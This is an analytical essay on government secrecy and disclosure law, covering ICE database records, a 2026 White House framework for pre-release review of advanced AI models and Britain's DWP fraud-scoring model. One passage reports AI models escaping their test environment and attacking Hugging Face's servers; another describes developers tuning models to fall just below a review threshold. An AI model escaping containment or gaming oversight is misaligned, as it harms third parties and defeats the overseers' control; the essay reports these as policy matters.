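The 2016 rule did not apply to the case because the requests predated it. ICE still lost much of its claim under one of the easiest standards for an agency to meet. A requester can make progress by asking the agency to defend each kind of information separately and by collecting examples of what it has already released. But this lawsuit took 11 years, and few people can keep one going that long.

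### When a system should be safe even if its design is public

In 1883 the linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy captures the whole system except the key. The enemy will probably learn how the cipher works eventually, and an army can change a key in minutes but may need years to replace a cipher that thousands of soldiers use. Saltzer and Schroeder's rule against secret designs applies Kerckhoffs's principle to computers, so a database should remain safe even when outsiders know its column names. Ptacek said in court that if anyone could attack a system using only its schema, the system was incompetently built.

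Kerckhoffs's principle is a rule for designing systems, and a particular agency may not have followed it. Mehta found that ICE's systems were "not impervious to breach", so hiding their structure might still slow an intruder down. But an agency that argues that disclosing a system's basic design would be catastrophic is also admitting that the system's security is poor, which oversight bodies should want to know.

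The principle does not cover an unpatched flaw, because the design has already failed there. Someone who reads the steps for exploiting finding S-1 can change stored scores without stealing a password, so there is a strong case for withholding those steps until the flaw is fixed.

Detection rules are harder to protect than encryption because many have no key that can stay secret when the method is public. If a city checks every claimant who deposits more than $3,000 in cash in a month, a fraudster who knows the rule can avoid the check by depositing $2,900. American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000. That threshold is public, and people split their deposits to stay below it, so Congress made splitting deposits for that purpose a crime. The government accepted some evasion in return for a clear rule, and used penalties to limit it.

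A threshold on a score, like the example city's top tenth, is usually less useful to a fraudster than a threshold on a single fact, because claimants can't see their scores. The city can also choose some cases at random, which works something like a secret key. It can announce that it checks 2 percent of all claimants this way, because the announcement doesn't reveal who will be next.

Officials can test each input against Cofone and Strandburg's four conditions for gaming, set out earlier. The two deposit inputs probably meet all four. Large deposits are only a rough sign of hidden income, and a fraudster can easily split them without becoming any more eligible for benefits. But suppose that missing payslips raise a claimant's score. If the city publishes that fact, more people will send their payslips, which is what the city wants, so this response isn't gaming. Officials will therefore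 keep too much secret if they withhold every input that people can change, without asking whether the change would defeat the rule's purpose.

### Harmless pieces that become harmful together

Officials sometimes concede that a record is harmless by itself but argue that an adversary could combine it with others. Lawyers call this the mosaic argument. The Supreme Court accepted a version of it in 1985, when it let the CIA withhold the names of researchers who had worked on a secret programme. Coffing also used it, stating in an affidavit that releasing CANVAS's schema would be more dangerous in combination with what was already public.

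People do what the argument describes. The requesters in the ICE case worked out some of the blacked-out words by comparing the redacted tables with older releases, and a hacker could use the same method. In one column, they found that ICE had apparently hidden "EARM", the name of part of its main database.

In *The Mosaic Theory, National Security, and the Freedom of Information Act* (2005), the legal scholar David Pozen criticised how agencies use this argument. He didn't deny that adversaries combine information, but he objected that the claim is almost impossible to disprove, because an official can always say that some unknown adversary might hold the missing pieces. Agencies could then keep any record secret, however dull. He thought courts had become too willing to accept such claims after the attacks of September 11, 2001, and that judges should demand more specific explanations.

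A good explanation would name the other pieces of information an attacker would need and say what the attacker could do with them all. Suppose the example city's contract names the software behind its upload page, a job advertisement gives the version, and the incident log shows when staff last updated it. An intruder could combine these to work out that the page still has a publicly known flaw. The city can defend blacking out the update dates until it fixes the flaw, but this argument doesn't justify withholding the whole contract, because removing the dates is enough to prevent the inference.

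### AI that finds flaws quickly

AI tools can now search code for flaws much faster and more cheaply than people can. There is evidence that this could make disclosure more dangerous, because an attacker can do more with each document. There is also evidence that it could make secrecy less protective, because an attacker can find the same information without the document.

In August 2025 the US defence research agency DARPA held the final of a contest for AI systems that find and repair software flaws. Working from source code, the finalists' systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted in widely used software. A city that publishes the code of a badly maintained tool therefore has more reason to worry than it did a few years ago. AI also makes it easier to sort through thousands of released pages, so the mosaic argument is probably stronger than it was when Pozen wrote.

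But AI can also find flaws without seeing a system's source code. In 2025 an automated tester made by the company XBOW did this on live systems and reached the top of the American rankings on HackerOne. People use HackerOne to report flaws to companies for rewards. If such a tool can find the flaw in a city's upload page by itself, withholding the test report gains the city little time. Defenders can use these tools too, and DARPA's finalists repaired 43 of the flaws they found.

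The effect seems to differ by type of record. An unpatched flaw is more dangerous to disclose than before, because an attacker can turn a description into a working attack more quickly, but it is also harder to keep secret for long. Disclosing a schema may matter less, since an automated attacker can easily make hundreds of guesses. Coffing's point about noise still applies if someone at the city is watching for those guesses.

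A public body could also test its own claim by giving one team of testers the disputed document and an AI tool, giving a similar team only the tool, and comparing how long each takes to break into a copy of the system. If both teams need about two days, the document helps an attacker very little. This would be better evidence than either expert gave in *Chapman*, though with only two teams the result could be partly due to luck.

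### Calculating the added risk

Officials often describe how bad an attack would be when they should be describing how much worse disclosure would make things. A simple formula separates the two:

> Added risk = (chance of harm if released − chance of harm if withheld) × loss if the harm happens

The table applies the method to the example city, and all its figures are invented. The chances for the model's inputs cover one year, and those for the flaw cover the 30 days the supplier has to repair it.

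| Information | Chance if withheld | Chance if released | Loss | Added risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature list without the two deposit inputs | 10% | 10.5% | $200,000 | $1,000 |
| The two deposit inputs | 10% | 25% | $200,000 | $30,000 |
| Finding S-1, before repair | 2% | 40% | $3,000,000 | $1,140,000 |

Releasing the main feature list raises the chance that a group of fraudsters evades the checks by half a percentage point, which adds $1,000 to the expected loss (0.5 percent of $200,000). An official who looked only at the total risk would report $21,000 (10.5 percent of $200,000), but most of that risk exists whether or not the city releases the list. For finding S-1, the increase is 38 percentage points, and the loss is larger because an intruder could change scores and copy claimants' files.

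Now suppose that AI tools make the flaw so easy to find that the chance of an attack is 30 percent even if the report stays secret, and release would still raise it to 40 percent. The added risk from release falls to $300,000, because secrecy now prevents fewer attacks. But the city's total risk under secrecy grows from $60,000 to $900,000. The city would do better to repair the flaw faster, or switch off the page until the repair is ready, than to argue about redactions.

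Nobody knows these probabilities exactly, so the city should try a pessimistic figure and see whether its decision changes. If the chance for the main feature list rose to 15 percent instead of 10.5, the added risk would still be only $10,000. For finding S-1, the added risk remains large even with a much more optimistic estimate. The formula is least useful for rare disasters, such as an attack on a water plant, where a small error in the probability greatly changes the answer.

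The law may not require this calculation. Exemption 7(E) sets a low standard, so an agency could perhaps withhold a record whose release adds $1,000 of risk. But an official who can choose what to release can use the numbers to decide, and a judge can question them when an agency must show foreseeable harm.

The calculation also leaves out what the public gains. The D.C. Circuit (2014) noted in a case about infrastructure records that people may want security documents to check that the government is protecting them adequately. In December 2026, twelve researchers told a federal court how they use ICE's individual records of arrests and detentions to study employment, schooling and health. They explain in *Declaration of Stan Veuger, et al* (Veuger, Asad and colleagues, 2026) that the records let them follow one person from arrest to deportation, but that their work suffers when ICE drops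 or redefines fields between releases. Researchers need to know what the fields mean to notice such changes, and that is much of what Long and Burnham asked for in 2010.

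## The unpublished federal rules for reviewing advanced AI models

In 2026 the White House refused to disclose the rules under which federal officials review the most capable AI models before companies release them, saying that doing so could damage national security. That claim is broader than ICE's argument in court that hackers could use the layout of its databases. The nonprofit that sued for the rules is not seeking the tests officials use to find dangerous models. The dispute is over whether the government can keep the procedure for overseeing the models secret as well as the tests.

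### One classified benchmark and one unclassified framework

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which gave agencies 60 days to create a benchmark and a framework. The benchmark measures how well a model can carry out cyberattacks, and any model above a threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026). The framework is a voluntary arrangement with AI developers about how the review works. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) notes that the order classifies the benchmarking process and the threshold but not the framework.

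Under the framework, a developer asks the government whether its new model is covered. If it is, the government gets access for up to 30 days before release. An earlier draft of the order allowed 90 days, according to a comment in *Trump signs executive order for AI testing*. The framework also lets chosen "trusted partners" use the model before the public. It is supposed to set rules on confidentiality, insider threats and intellectual property.

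Ten days after the order, before the framework existed, the government restricted two models. On June 12, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls, sent Anthropic a directive. The Brennan Center (2026) describes it as a ban on foreigners using Claude Fable 5. According to Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), the directive led to the worldwide suspension of Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 within ninety minutes, and nobody had ever used that export authority to control access to an AI model. An essay published by the Harvard Law Review treats the export rules as a strained fit for this purpose. The department first let selected trusted partners use Mythos 5 again, then lifted all the controls on June 30.

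On July 14 the White House announced GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse for software flaws that the June order had also called for. Companies report vulnerabilities to it, and it decides which ones need attention first. Protect Democracy alleges that the government has not disclosed the participants, the terms of their participation or the program's legal authority. Participating companies appear to rely on a 2015 law that protects them from lawsuits when they share information. That protection lapsed for about six weeks in the fall of 2025 and was due to expire again on September 30, 2026. A senior official said the effort would be "fundamentally challenged" without the protection. Congress therefore had to consider renewing it before the public had seen the program's terms.

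The framework was ready by early August. The Next Web reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on a draft. An official told reporters that "just because things are unclassified" did not mean the White House would "broadcast them to everyone". Forlini (2026) reports in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that officials went through the framework with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and other companies on August 4. Companies that were not invited had to rely on leaks. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reports that the models would stay in high-security environments, with detailed logs of who used them. Officials from several offices would take part in the review.

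### The case for keeping the rules secret

In August the administration said in its defence that the document touched on national security and was still changing, according to The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (2026). This argument can be made much more fully.

The threshold is the clearest case for secrecy. A developer who knew the threshold could train a model to score just below it and avoid the review. A foreign intelligence service could learn from it which kinds of attack worry American officials and which kinds their tests miss. Officials also can't replace a disclosed benchmark as quickly as a leaked password. However, the order allows officials to share the threshold with developers "as appropriate", which weakens the argument about developers avoiding review but not the one about foreign governments.

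A list of trusted partners could also help an attacker choose targets. A partner may have early access to a model that finds software flaws faster than people can repair them. A spy who couldn't break into Anthropic might find it easier to break into one of the customers on the list. The list would also show which companies had not had a chance to check their own defences with the model.

An incident in July 2026 suggests how much damage a stolen model could do. Models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. About 1,200 AI agents coordinated and about 700 joined the attack, according to an analysis by the evaluation groups METR and Redwood Research that Protect Democracy cites.

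Confidentiality may also help officials learn more. A company that joins the review tells the government about an unreleased product and the customers waiting for it. If rivals could get those details through FOIA, the company might share less or leave, and officials would know less about the models that worry them most. Similarly, a company has little reason to report an unrepaired flaw through GOLD EAGLE if the report might become public. Congress accepted this reasoning in the 2015 law, which exempts from FOIA certain cybersecurity information that companies share with the government.

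### What the critics asked for

Protect Democracy's *Freedom of Information Act Request for Records Relating to Federal Oversight* (2026) went to federal agencies on August 7. It asked for the text of the framework, the terms of participation in GOLD EAGLE, and records showing which companies take part in each program and what law authorises it. The group sued four agencies on September 1 and asked for an injunction to speed up the release. In its complaint, it said the classified benchmark and thresholds "are not the subject of these requests".

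Protect Democracy argues that Congress can't oversee a program whose terms it hasn't seen, and that courts can't review decisions they can't identify. A company that officials leave off the list of trusted partners can't find out why, while a competitor may already be using the new model. The group also worries about favouritism, and its request cites press reports that the president takes a close interest in companies' donations. The request gives no example of a donation that affected a decision about an AI model, but the public would need to know the selection criteria, and probably the partners' names, to check whether any donation had done so.

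The Hugging Face incident also supports the critics. OpenAI and the outside evaluators published detailed accounts within about six weeks, and Protect Democracy contends that independent experts now can't tell whether the government tests for the same failure. But OpenAI was explaining a past incident and its planned fixes, whereas a description of current government tests could show an adversary what they miss. Still, the published accounts show that people can discuss a model's dangerous behaviour in some detail without releasing the model.

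Gold (2026) reports in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* that more than two dozen organisations of the left and right signed a letter in September urging the White House to release the framework. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute told The Daily Signal that there might be good reasons to classify the benchmark, but "no good reason to hide how the program works". In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) asks whether the framework stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. A government that runs its own safety tests would want to know whether it must now wait for the US government to finish its review.

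Much depends on whether the framework is really voluntary. Just Security notes that the order creates no mandatory licensing, and argues that the president could not have imposed it without a statute. But the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the framework voluntary "in name only". The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) also calls the order an involuntary licensing regime in practice, citing the action against Fable and the apparent limits on OpenAI's GPT-5.6, which went only to a small set of American companies at the government's request.

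The framework resembles a contract if a developer can decline the review without consequences, and the public then has a weaker claim to read every clause. But if declining risks another directive like the one of June 12, the framework works more like a regulation, which agencies normally have to publish. The June directive makes the critics' reading plausible, but it does not prove that officials would punish a company for staying out.

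### The response of October 30

The White House's Office of Science and Technology Policy made the first release in September, with nearly all of its 132 pages blacked out. According to *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026), readers could learn little except that the office's director, Michael Kratsios, and another senior official, Ethan Klein, had taken part in the discussions. On September 15, Protect Democracy narrowed its request to the framework's text, the GOLD EAGLE terms that companies had received, documents identifying the trusted partners, and records of the legal authority for both programs.

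The Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD), which coordinates federal cybersecurity policy, answered on October 30 for all four agencies. It had found 30 records totalling 60 pages, and it withheld every page. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the letter and the accompanying Vaughn index, which divide the records as follows:

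| Records | Pages | Dates (2026) | Exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | 7 | July 31 | 1, 3 and 5 |
| Draft of an executive order on AI security, with discussion between ONCD and Justice Department lawyers | 7 | May 24 | 5 |
| 28 emails and letters telling AI developers which trusted partners could use a model early | 46 | June 25 to September 17 | 1, 3 and 4 |

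Exemption 1 covers classified information, and the letter warns that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security". ONCD relies on the 2015 cybersecurity law for Exemption 3, which covers secrets protected by other statutes. It claims Exemption 4, for confidential business information, because it derived the names of the trusted partners from customer lists that companies had submitted in confidence. It claims Exemption 5 for presidential communications, internal deliberations and lawyers' advice.

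Despite the refusal, the index shows that officials were already approving trusted partners on June 25, five weeks before the date on the framework. It also shows that the only record ONCD offered on legal authority is a draft written nine days before the president signed the June order. If ONCD's search was thorough, these agencies may have no final document explaining which law authorises the review.

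The index also lists no terms of participation for GOLD EAGLE, perhaps because none exist in writing. But the terms may be in the files of the Department of Homeland Security and the Pentagon, which helped launch the clearinghouse and which Protect Democracy did not sue. A new records request to those two departments would be an easy way to find out.

The refusal came despite a September agreement between the two sides, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. It also fits poorly with ONCD's earlier statements about its practice. In March, ONCD's *Implementing the Freedom of Information Act and Privacy Act* (2026) promised "the fullest possible disclosure" of records. ONCD's *2025 Chief FOIA Officer Report* (2026) says the office's response letters confirm that it has considered whether disclosure would cause foreseeable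 harm. Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the exemptions by November 6, and nobody appears to have reported a ruling or a further release since.

### Which claims of harm are strong

The ten layers that apply to a city's scoring tool also apply to this program, although the "suppliers" here are the participating companies. The last column is an assessment of the harm that disclosure might do, not of whether a court would let the government withhold the record.

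| Layer | What it means here | Status | Claim of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| That the system exists | The review and GOLD EAGLE | Public | None |
| Purpose and legal basis | The order's aims; the law that authorises the review | Aims public; draft order withheld | Strong for lawyers' advice; weak for the name of a statute |
| Cost and supplier | AI developers and trusted partners | Partners withheld; press has named some developers | Strong for partners with an unreleased model; weak for most developers |
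| Rules for its use | The framework; GOLD EAGLE's terms | Framework withheld; no terms listed | Weak for the procedure |
| Error rates and effects | How many models officials reviewed or delayed, and how often they were wrong | Not requested | Weak for totals |
| Input features and thresholds | The benchmark and the threshold | Classified; not requested | Strong |
| Code and model weights | The companies' unreleased models | Not requested | Strong |
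| Network set-up | Where and how the government stores the models | Perhaps partly in the framework | Strong |
| Unfixed vulnerabilities | Flaws reported to GOLD EAGLE | Not requested | Strong until repair |
| Incidents | Leaks or misuse during a review | Not requested | Strong only while the hole is open |

Protect Democracy did not ask for most of the layers where the claim of harm is strong. The government can still argue that the requested records contain some of the same information. The framework might, for instance, state the threshold or describe the room where officials test a model, but ONCD could black out those passages. ONCD says instead that it can't reasonably separate any part of the seven pages for release. That is hard to believe, because the published order already lists the subjects the framework has to cover, so an adversary would probably learn nothing new from the headings.

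In August an official implied that the framework was unclassified, which also weakens the Exemption 1 claim. The official may have been wrong or overlooked a classified passage, or someone may have classified the document later. Executive Order 13526, the 2009 order on classification, allows officials to classify a document after a FOIA request arrives, but only one document at a time and with a senior official's involvement. A judge could ask who classified this one and when. If it was already classified on August 4, a judge might also ask whether everyone the companies sent to the meeting had a security clearance. Still, judges usually defer to officials on national security, so the government could well win this point if it documented the classification properly.

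Exemption 5 fits the draft order much better than the framework. The draft predates the decision and includes legal advice, which the exemption is meant to protect. The framework is a finished policy that officials have shared with companies. In 2001 the Supreme Court refused to treat papers that Native American tribes had sent to a federal agency as internal, because the tribes were pursuing their own interests. AI developers also have their own interests, but here the government sent the framework to them.

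The privilege for presidential communications is harder to assess. Agencies can use Exemption 5 to protect a president's confidential communications, so Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, who filed his own request for the framework, went too far when he told The Daily Signal that ONCD and the other agencies "do not have executive privilege". Still, in 2013 a federal judge in Washington ordered the release of an unclassified presidential directive on global development that agencies were already following. The judge objected to governing by secret law, and the same objection could apply to rules that officials use to review each new model.

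The 2015 cybersecurity law seems a poor fit for both groups of records to which ONCD applied it. It protects "cyber threat indicators" and "defensive measures" that companies share with the government, such as a description of a flaw or a technique for blocking an attack. A procedure the government wrote for reviewing models is neither, and a customer's name isn't obviously one either. The law might cover a paragraph on how to guard a model against theft, if a company supplied it.

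The government's best claim to secrecy is for the names of the trusted partners. The names came from the companies, which normally keep customer lists private, and a spy could use them. That claim weakens once a model is on public sale, because breaking into a partner no longer gives early access. The claim also doesn't cover all 46 pages. ONCD could black out the names and release the date of each message, the number of partners it approved and any standard wording about their duties. Readers could then see how many companies got early access and compare the numbers before and after the framework took effect.

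Releasing the names of the AI developers that joined the review would probably do less harm. Reporters have already named several companies that commented on the draft or attended the August meeting, and it is well known that OpenAI and Anthropic build advanced models. A smaller company might have a better reason to keep its name secret if publishing it would reveal that the company was about to release a model powerful enough to need review.

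If ONCD applied the same care to the framework, it could release:

- the steps of the review and the deadline for each;
- the offices that decide whether a model is covered, and any way for a developer to object;
- the criteria for choosing trusted partners;
- the limits on what the government may do with a model while it has access.

ONCD could withhold the threshold, the storage arrangements and any technical detail about the tests. A company outside the program could then work out how to join it, and Congress could judge whether 30 days is long enough for a serious review. If ONCD still insists that it can't separate the secret parts from the rest, the judge can read the pages privately. In the ICE case, the volume of records led to a years-long fight over line-by-line review, but this framework is only seven pages long.

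## Secrecy about systems that score benefit claimants

People who claim benefits usually can't read the rules of the systems that score them, whereas AI companies were able to read the White House framework that officials apply to their models. Claimants also have less money than those companies to challenge the results. Officials keep the scoring systems secret to stop fraud. That often justifies withholding particular details, such as the two deposit inputs in the example city's tool, but the same secrecy can hide whether a system works and treats people fairly.

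Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) has spent years in disputes over one such system. New claimants of Universal Credit, the main benefit for people of working age, can ask for a repayable advance to cover their bills until the first payment arrives. DWP used to require applicants to attend an appointment before it paid an advance. After it began taking applications online, it received some 100,000 suspected fraudulent claims in about 18 months, worth between £98 million and £147 million, as Trendall (2026) reports in *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?* DWP responded with several new checks, including a machine-learning model that it trained on the outcomes of earlier requests. The model estimates the probability that a request is fraudulent, and staff review high-risk requests before DWP pays them.

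### Section 31 and the public-interest test

Section 31(1)(a) of the UK's Freedom of Information Act 2000 covers information whose release "would, or would be likely to, prejudice the prevention or detection of crime". A public body that relies on it has to show three things:

- the harm it fears concerns the prevention or detection of crime;
- release would cause that harm, and the harm would be real and not trivial;
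- the risk of the harm is significant.

"Would" normally means that the harm is more likely than not. "Would be likely to" is easier to meet, because a real and significant risk can be enough even if the probability of harm is below 50%.

Under British law, a body that proves all this must still release the information unless the public interest in withholding it is greater than the public interest in releasing it. Exemption 7(E) in the American FOIA has no public-interest test. Suppose a list of warning signs would help a few fraudsters slightly and help thousands of wrongly flagged claimants a great deal. A British official has to weigh the benefit to claimants against the risk of fraud, but an American official only has to consider the risk of fraud.

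The official weighs the public interest as it stood when the body should have answered the request, so evidence that appears later doesn't count. If the body refuses the request, the requester can ask it to review the decision, then complain to the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), then appeal to the First-tier Tribunal, a specialist court.

### What DWP released and refused

*Algorithmic Accountability in the UK* (Currie and Spring 2025) examined 51 freedom of information requests about automated fraud detection that people had sent to the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) through a public website since 2018. DWP answered seven in full and 24 in part. Its most common ground for refusal was section 31 of the Freedom of Information Act, which covers law enforcement. For four requests, it released documents only after the requester complained to the Information Commissioner's Office.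 Others who had asked for the same information but had not complained did not receive it. This is hard to reconcile with a serious fear that fraudsters would use the information, because a document released to one person under the Act is in effect released to everyone.

The ICO has nevertheless mostly sided with DWP. On July 3, 2024, it decided a complaint about DWP's machine-learning models for Universal Credit fraud. DWP had disclosed some information and withheld the rest under section 31. In the ICO's *Department for Work and Pensions* (2024), the Commissioner allowed the withholding but found that DWP had made its additional disclosures too late. The same month, DWP said in its annual report that it had tested the advances model for fairness and found no immediate concerns. It did not publish the results, because they might "allow fraudsters to understand how the model operates", according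 to the Public Law Project, a legal charity.

Besides section 31, the Act's cost limit can also prevent disclosure. Solicitors Journal's *Lotz v Information Commissioner* describes a 2026 case about a different DWP algorithm, which set the order in which people moved to Universal Credit. The tribunal found that DWP held more information than it had admitted, but the requester still didn't get it because finding it would have cost more than the Act requires a public body to spend.

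### *Hurfurt v Information Commissioner*

In April 2022 Jake Hurfurt, a researcher at the campaign group Big Brother Watch, asked DWP for the data protection impact assessments of the unit that runs its advances model. These are written analyses of how a project could harm the people whose data it uses. DWP had five that covered profiling, machine learning or AI. It refused to release any, then sent redacted copies in February 2023, after an ICO caseworker visited to read the originals. The ICO accepted the remaining redactions, and Hurfurt appealed. He represented himself at a two-day hearing in May 2024. The judge was ill for a long period, and the decision came out in March 2026, almost four years after the request.

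The First-tier Tribunal's *Jake Hurfurt v Information Commissioner & Anor* (2026) shows how weak some of DWP's evidence was. DWP gave the tribunal press reports about two gangs that had used stolen identities or fake documents to steal large sums in benefits. One gang, whose false claims came to £53.9 million, applied again each time DWP turned it down. The tribunal saw no suggestion that either gang had used inside knowledge of how DWP processes data.

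The tribunal heard part of the evidence in a closed session, without Hurfurt. He could suggest questions beforehand, and afterwards he received a "gist", a summary that the tribunal had approved. According to the gist, a DWP witness said that criminals exchange information for use in fraud. She did not know whether they exchanged anything about DWP's systems that wasn't already public, because that was another team's job.

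In the closed session, the ICO's barrister, who supported DWP's case overall, questioned a witness about redactions to the sections on risk. The next morning DWP announced that it had reconsidered and would release its scores for data protection risks and some of the text. By the end of the case, it had released most of the assessment that covers the advances model. Hurfurt lost his appeal but got much of what DWP had refused him in 2022, partly because the barrister could read the redacted text and had asked about it.

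The tribunal gave DWP's own opinion of the danger no significant weight. It thought much of the withheld material should never have been in the assessments, since DWP had used them as general risk assessments and had failed to separate risks to its systems from risks to claimants' data. This helped DWP in practice, because the two were so mixed together that the tribunal thought separating them would leave only meaningless fragments. An official who may want to publish an assessment later should put the security details in an annex from the start, as the example city did with finding S-1.

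Everyone in the case, including Hurfurt, agreed that DWP could hide its cyber-security measures. That seems right, and Bureau of AI's *UK DWP hack that locked benefits claimants out of online services* (2026) describes an attack that shut claimants out for days. They disagreed about less technical matters, such as what each project does, how teams work and how DWP shares data. The tribunal accepted that releasing these details would help criminals too. It reasoned that a fraudster who learned which benefits DWP was watching would move to another, just as a thief prefers a street without cameras. It also accepted a mosaic argument, that an assessment's date and subject together might reveal the state of the software. But DWP kept no register of what it had already disclosed, so it would have struggled to say what each new disclosure would add.

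In weighing the public interest, the tribunal treated DWP's confusing privacy policy as a reason for disclosure. Against disclosure, it considered the cost of fraud, the danger to people whose data criminals might steal, and the supervision of DWP already provided by the ICO and the National Audit Office. It gave little support to DWP's argument that officials would write less if they feared disclosure. It seems to have been heavily influenced by the fact that most of the hidden text had nothing to do with bias or automated decisions, so releasing it would have told the public little about either. The tribunal dismissed the appeal and said the decision set no precedent.

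One part of this reasoning now looks weak. The tribunal observed that DWP doesn't process data by reference to protected characteristics, which are traits covered by British equality law, such as age, race and disability. But a model can treat age groups differently without using age as an input if other data it uses varies with age. By the time the decision came out, DWP had published figures showing such differences. The tribunal could not use them when weighing the public interest because it had to assess the public interest as of May 2022.

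### The fairness analysis

In late 2024 DWP gave the Public Law Project an 11-page "fairness analysis" of the advances model, dated that February. DWP had found statistically significant differences by age, disability, marital status and nationality in how often the model referred people to staff and in what happened to those referrals, according to Computer Weekly's *DWP 'fairness analysis' reveals bias in AI fraud detection system*. But it blacked out the details, so readers couldn't tell, for example, which age groups the model flagged too often. Officials said this was to stop people from gaming the system.

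That reason is stronger against gangs that use stolen identities, since they could choose identities from the groups that the model flags least. It is weaker for people who claim under their own identity, because they cannot change their age. DWP nevertheless published the figures by group seven months later.

DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025) covers requests made between April 2024 and March 2025. For each group, analysts calculated the share of requests that the model flagged as high risk, and the share of those flags that staff confirmed by refusing the advance. They then divided each share by the same share for the largest group:

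> Relative likelihood = rate for the group ÷ rate for the comparison group

A result of 1 means the two groups fared the same. DWP calls a difference "notable" if the result is below 0.80 or above 1.25.

| Group | Compared with | Likelihood that the model flagged them | Likelihood that a flag was correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Aged 25–34 | Aged 35–44 | 1.13 | 1.22 |
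| Aged 45–54 | Aged 35–44 | 1.35 | 0.86 |
| Aged 55–65 | Aged 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Aged 66 and over | Aged 35–44 | 49.24 | 0.23 |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 |
| People who reported an illness | People who did not | 0.37 | 0.55 |

The model flagged people aged 55 to 65 almost three times as often as those aged 35 to 44, but its flags on the older group were correct much less often. The figure of 49 for the oldest group matters less than it looks because those claimants made up only 0.1 percent of the data. The model's flags were about as accurate for non-UK nationals as for UK nationals. But it flagged non-UK nationals more than twice as often, so it also wrongly flagged them more than twice as often per request.

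DWP treats a result as good when a group's flag rate and the share of its flags that are right are both higher or both lower than the comparison group's. The result for couples passes this test because both were lower than for single people. But the model flagged couples almost as often as single people (0.83 times), while those flags were right only about a quarter as often (0.24 times). Multiplying the two ratios shows that flags on couples led to about a fifth as many refusals per request. This looks like the same problem that DWP acknowledged for older claimants, and outsiders can see it only because DWP published the numbers.

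The analysis has large gaps, and age is the only protected characteristic in the 2025 results. DWP did not test for race or sex because fewer than 70 percent of flagged claimants had answered its optional questions about them. It also did not use reporting an illness as a proxy for disability, or being in a couple as a proxy for marital status, because it decided that neither was close enough to the definition in equality law.

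DWP concluded that there were "minimal concerns" of discrimination, kept the model running and promised to retrain it. Its main defence, in 2024 and again in 2025, was that a person always makes the final decision. Computer Weekly pointed out that the 2024 analysis did not consider automation bias, people's tendency to trust what a computer recommends. DWP has a reasonable answer, because it mixes the model's flags with a control group of other requests and doesn't tell staff which are which. Staff may therefore correct many of the model's mistakes, but they cannot stop it from referring more older people and foreigners for checks. DWP says these checks delay a legitimate payment by a median of one day, which is a small harm for most people, though a median does not show how long the slowest cases take.

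In August 2026 the IMA, a watchdog for the rights of EU citizens in Britain, reported on a private inspection of the model. Its *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026) says the IMA was satisfied from restricted material that nationality "is not a risk factor in the model". This rules out direct use of nationality as the explanation for the difference between UK and non-UK nationals, which presumably comes from other inputs that vary with nationality.

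### What the model caught, and whether publication helped fraudsters

In December 2025 DWP's most senior official told Parliament's Public Accounts Committee that over three years the model had identified about 7,000 high-risk requests that staff then refused, saving less than £5 million. Trendall calculates that this is about 2,300 refusals a year, or less than 0.2 percent of the number of advances DWP pays. DWP did not say whether the model had saved more than it cost. DWP credits its other checks with preventing far more fraud indirectly.

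These figures show how many flags were right, but the public would need the total number of flags to work out how many were wrong. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, its entry in the UK's algorithm register, withholds even the scale of the model's use, citing section 31. Big Brother Watch's *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk* puts that scale at around one million people in a year. It is hard to see how a fraudster could use a count of requests or flags, so this seems to be where DWP's secrecy harms the public most for the least protection.

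DWP says the model is 2.9 times better at finding fraud than a random sample. It describes the sample as combining low-risk and high-risk requests "in equal proportions", which must mean the same fraction of each group, because if half the sample were high-risk requests, the model could be at most twice as good. The rate at which the sample finds fraud is unknown, so the model's rate is also unknown.

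The published figures allow a rough guess at how often the model's flags are correct. DWP's highest estimate of fraud and error in advances for 2024–25 is £60 million out of £0.8 billion, or 7.5 percent. If 7.5 percent of requests were fraudulent, about 22 percent of the requests flagged by a model 2.9 times better than chance would be fraudulent. The true share could be quite different, since this calculation uses the proportion of money rather than of requests and leaves out fraud that other checks stopped. DWP could settle the matter by publishing the share of flagged requests that proved fraudulent.

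Nobody has reported a measured rise in fraud since DWP released these documents. In fact, the share of Universal Credit spending lost to fraud fell from 8.0 percent in 2024–25 to 6.8 percent in 2025–26, according to the National Audit Office's *Report on Accounts* (2026). But this is weak evidence that publication was harmless:

- DWP's *Background Information and Methodology Note* (2026) shows that analysts drew their samples between July 2024 and August 2025, so hardly any of the cases came after the July 2025 release.
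- The figure covers all of Universal Credit, not just advances.
- Fraud was already falling for other reasons. OBR's *Welfare trends report* (2026), by Britain's official budget forecaster, points to new anti-fraud policies and to the declining share of people who first claimed during the pandemic.

According to Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Permanent Secretary at the Department for Work and Pensions* (2026), DWP also told the committee that it has no formal programme of random checks to measure fraud in advances. But staff already review a random sample of requests to test the model. If DWP tracked the share they refuse each month, it could see whether that share rose after a disclosure. That would be better evidence for the next tribunal than press reports about stolen identities. The best place to start looking for newer figures is the assessment of the model's effectiveness that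 DWP sent to the committee in July 2026.

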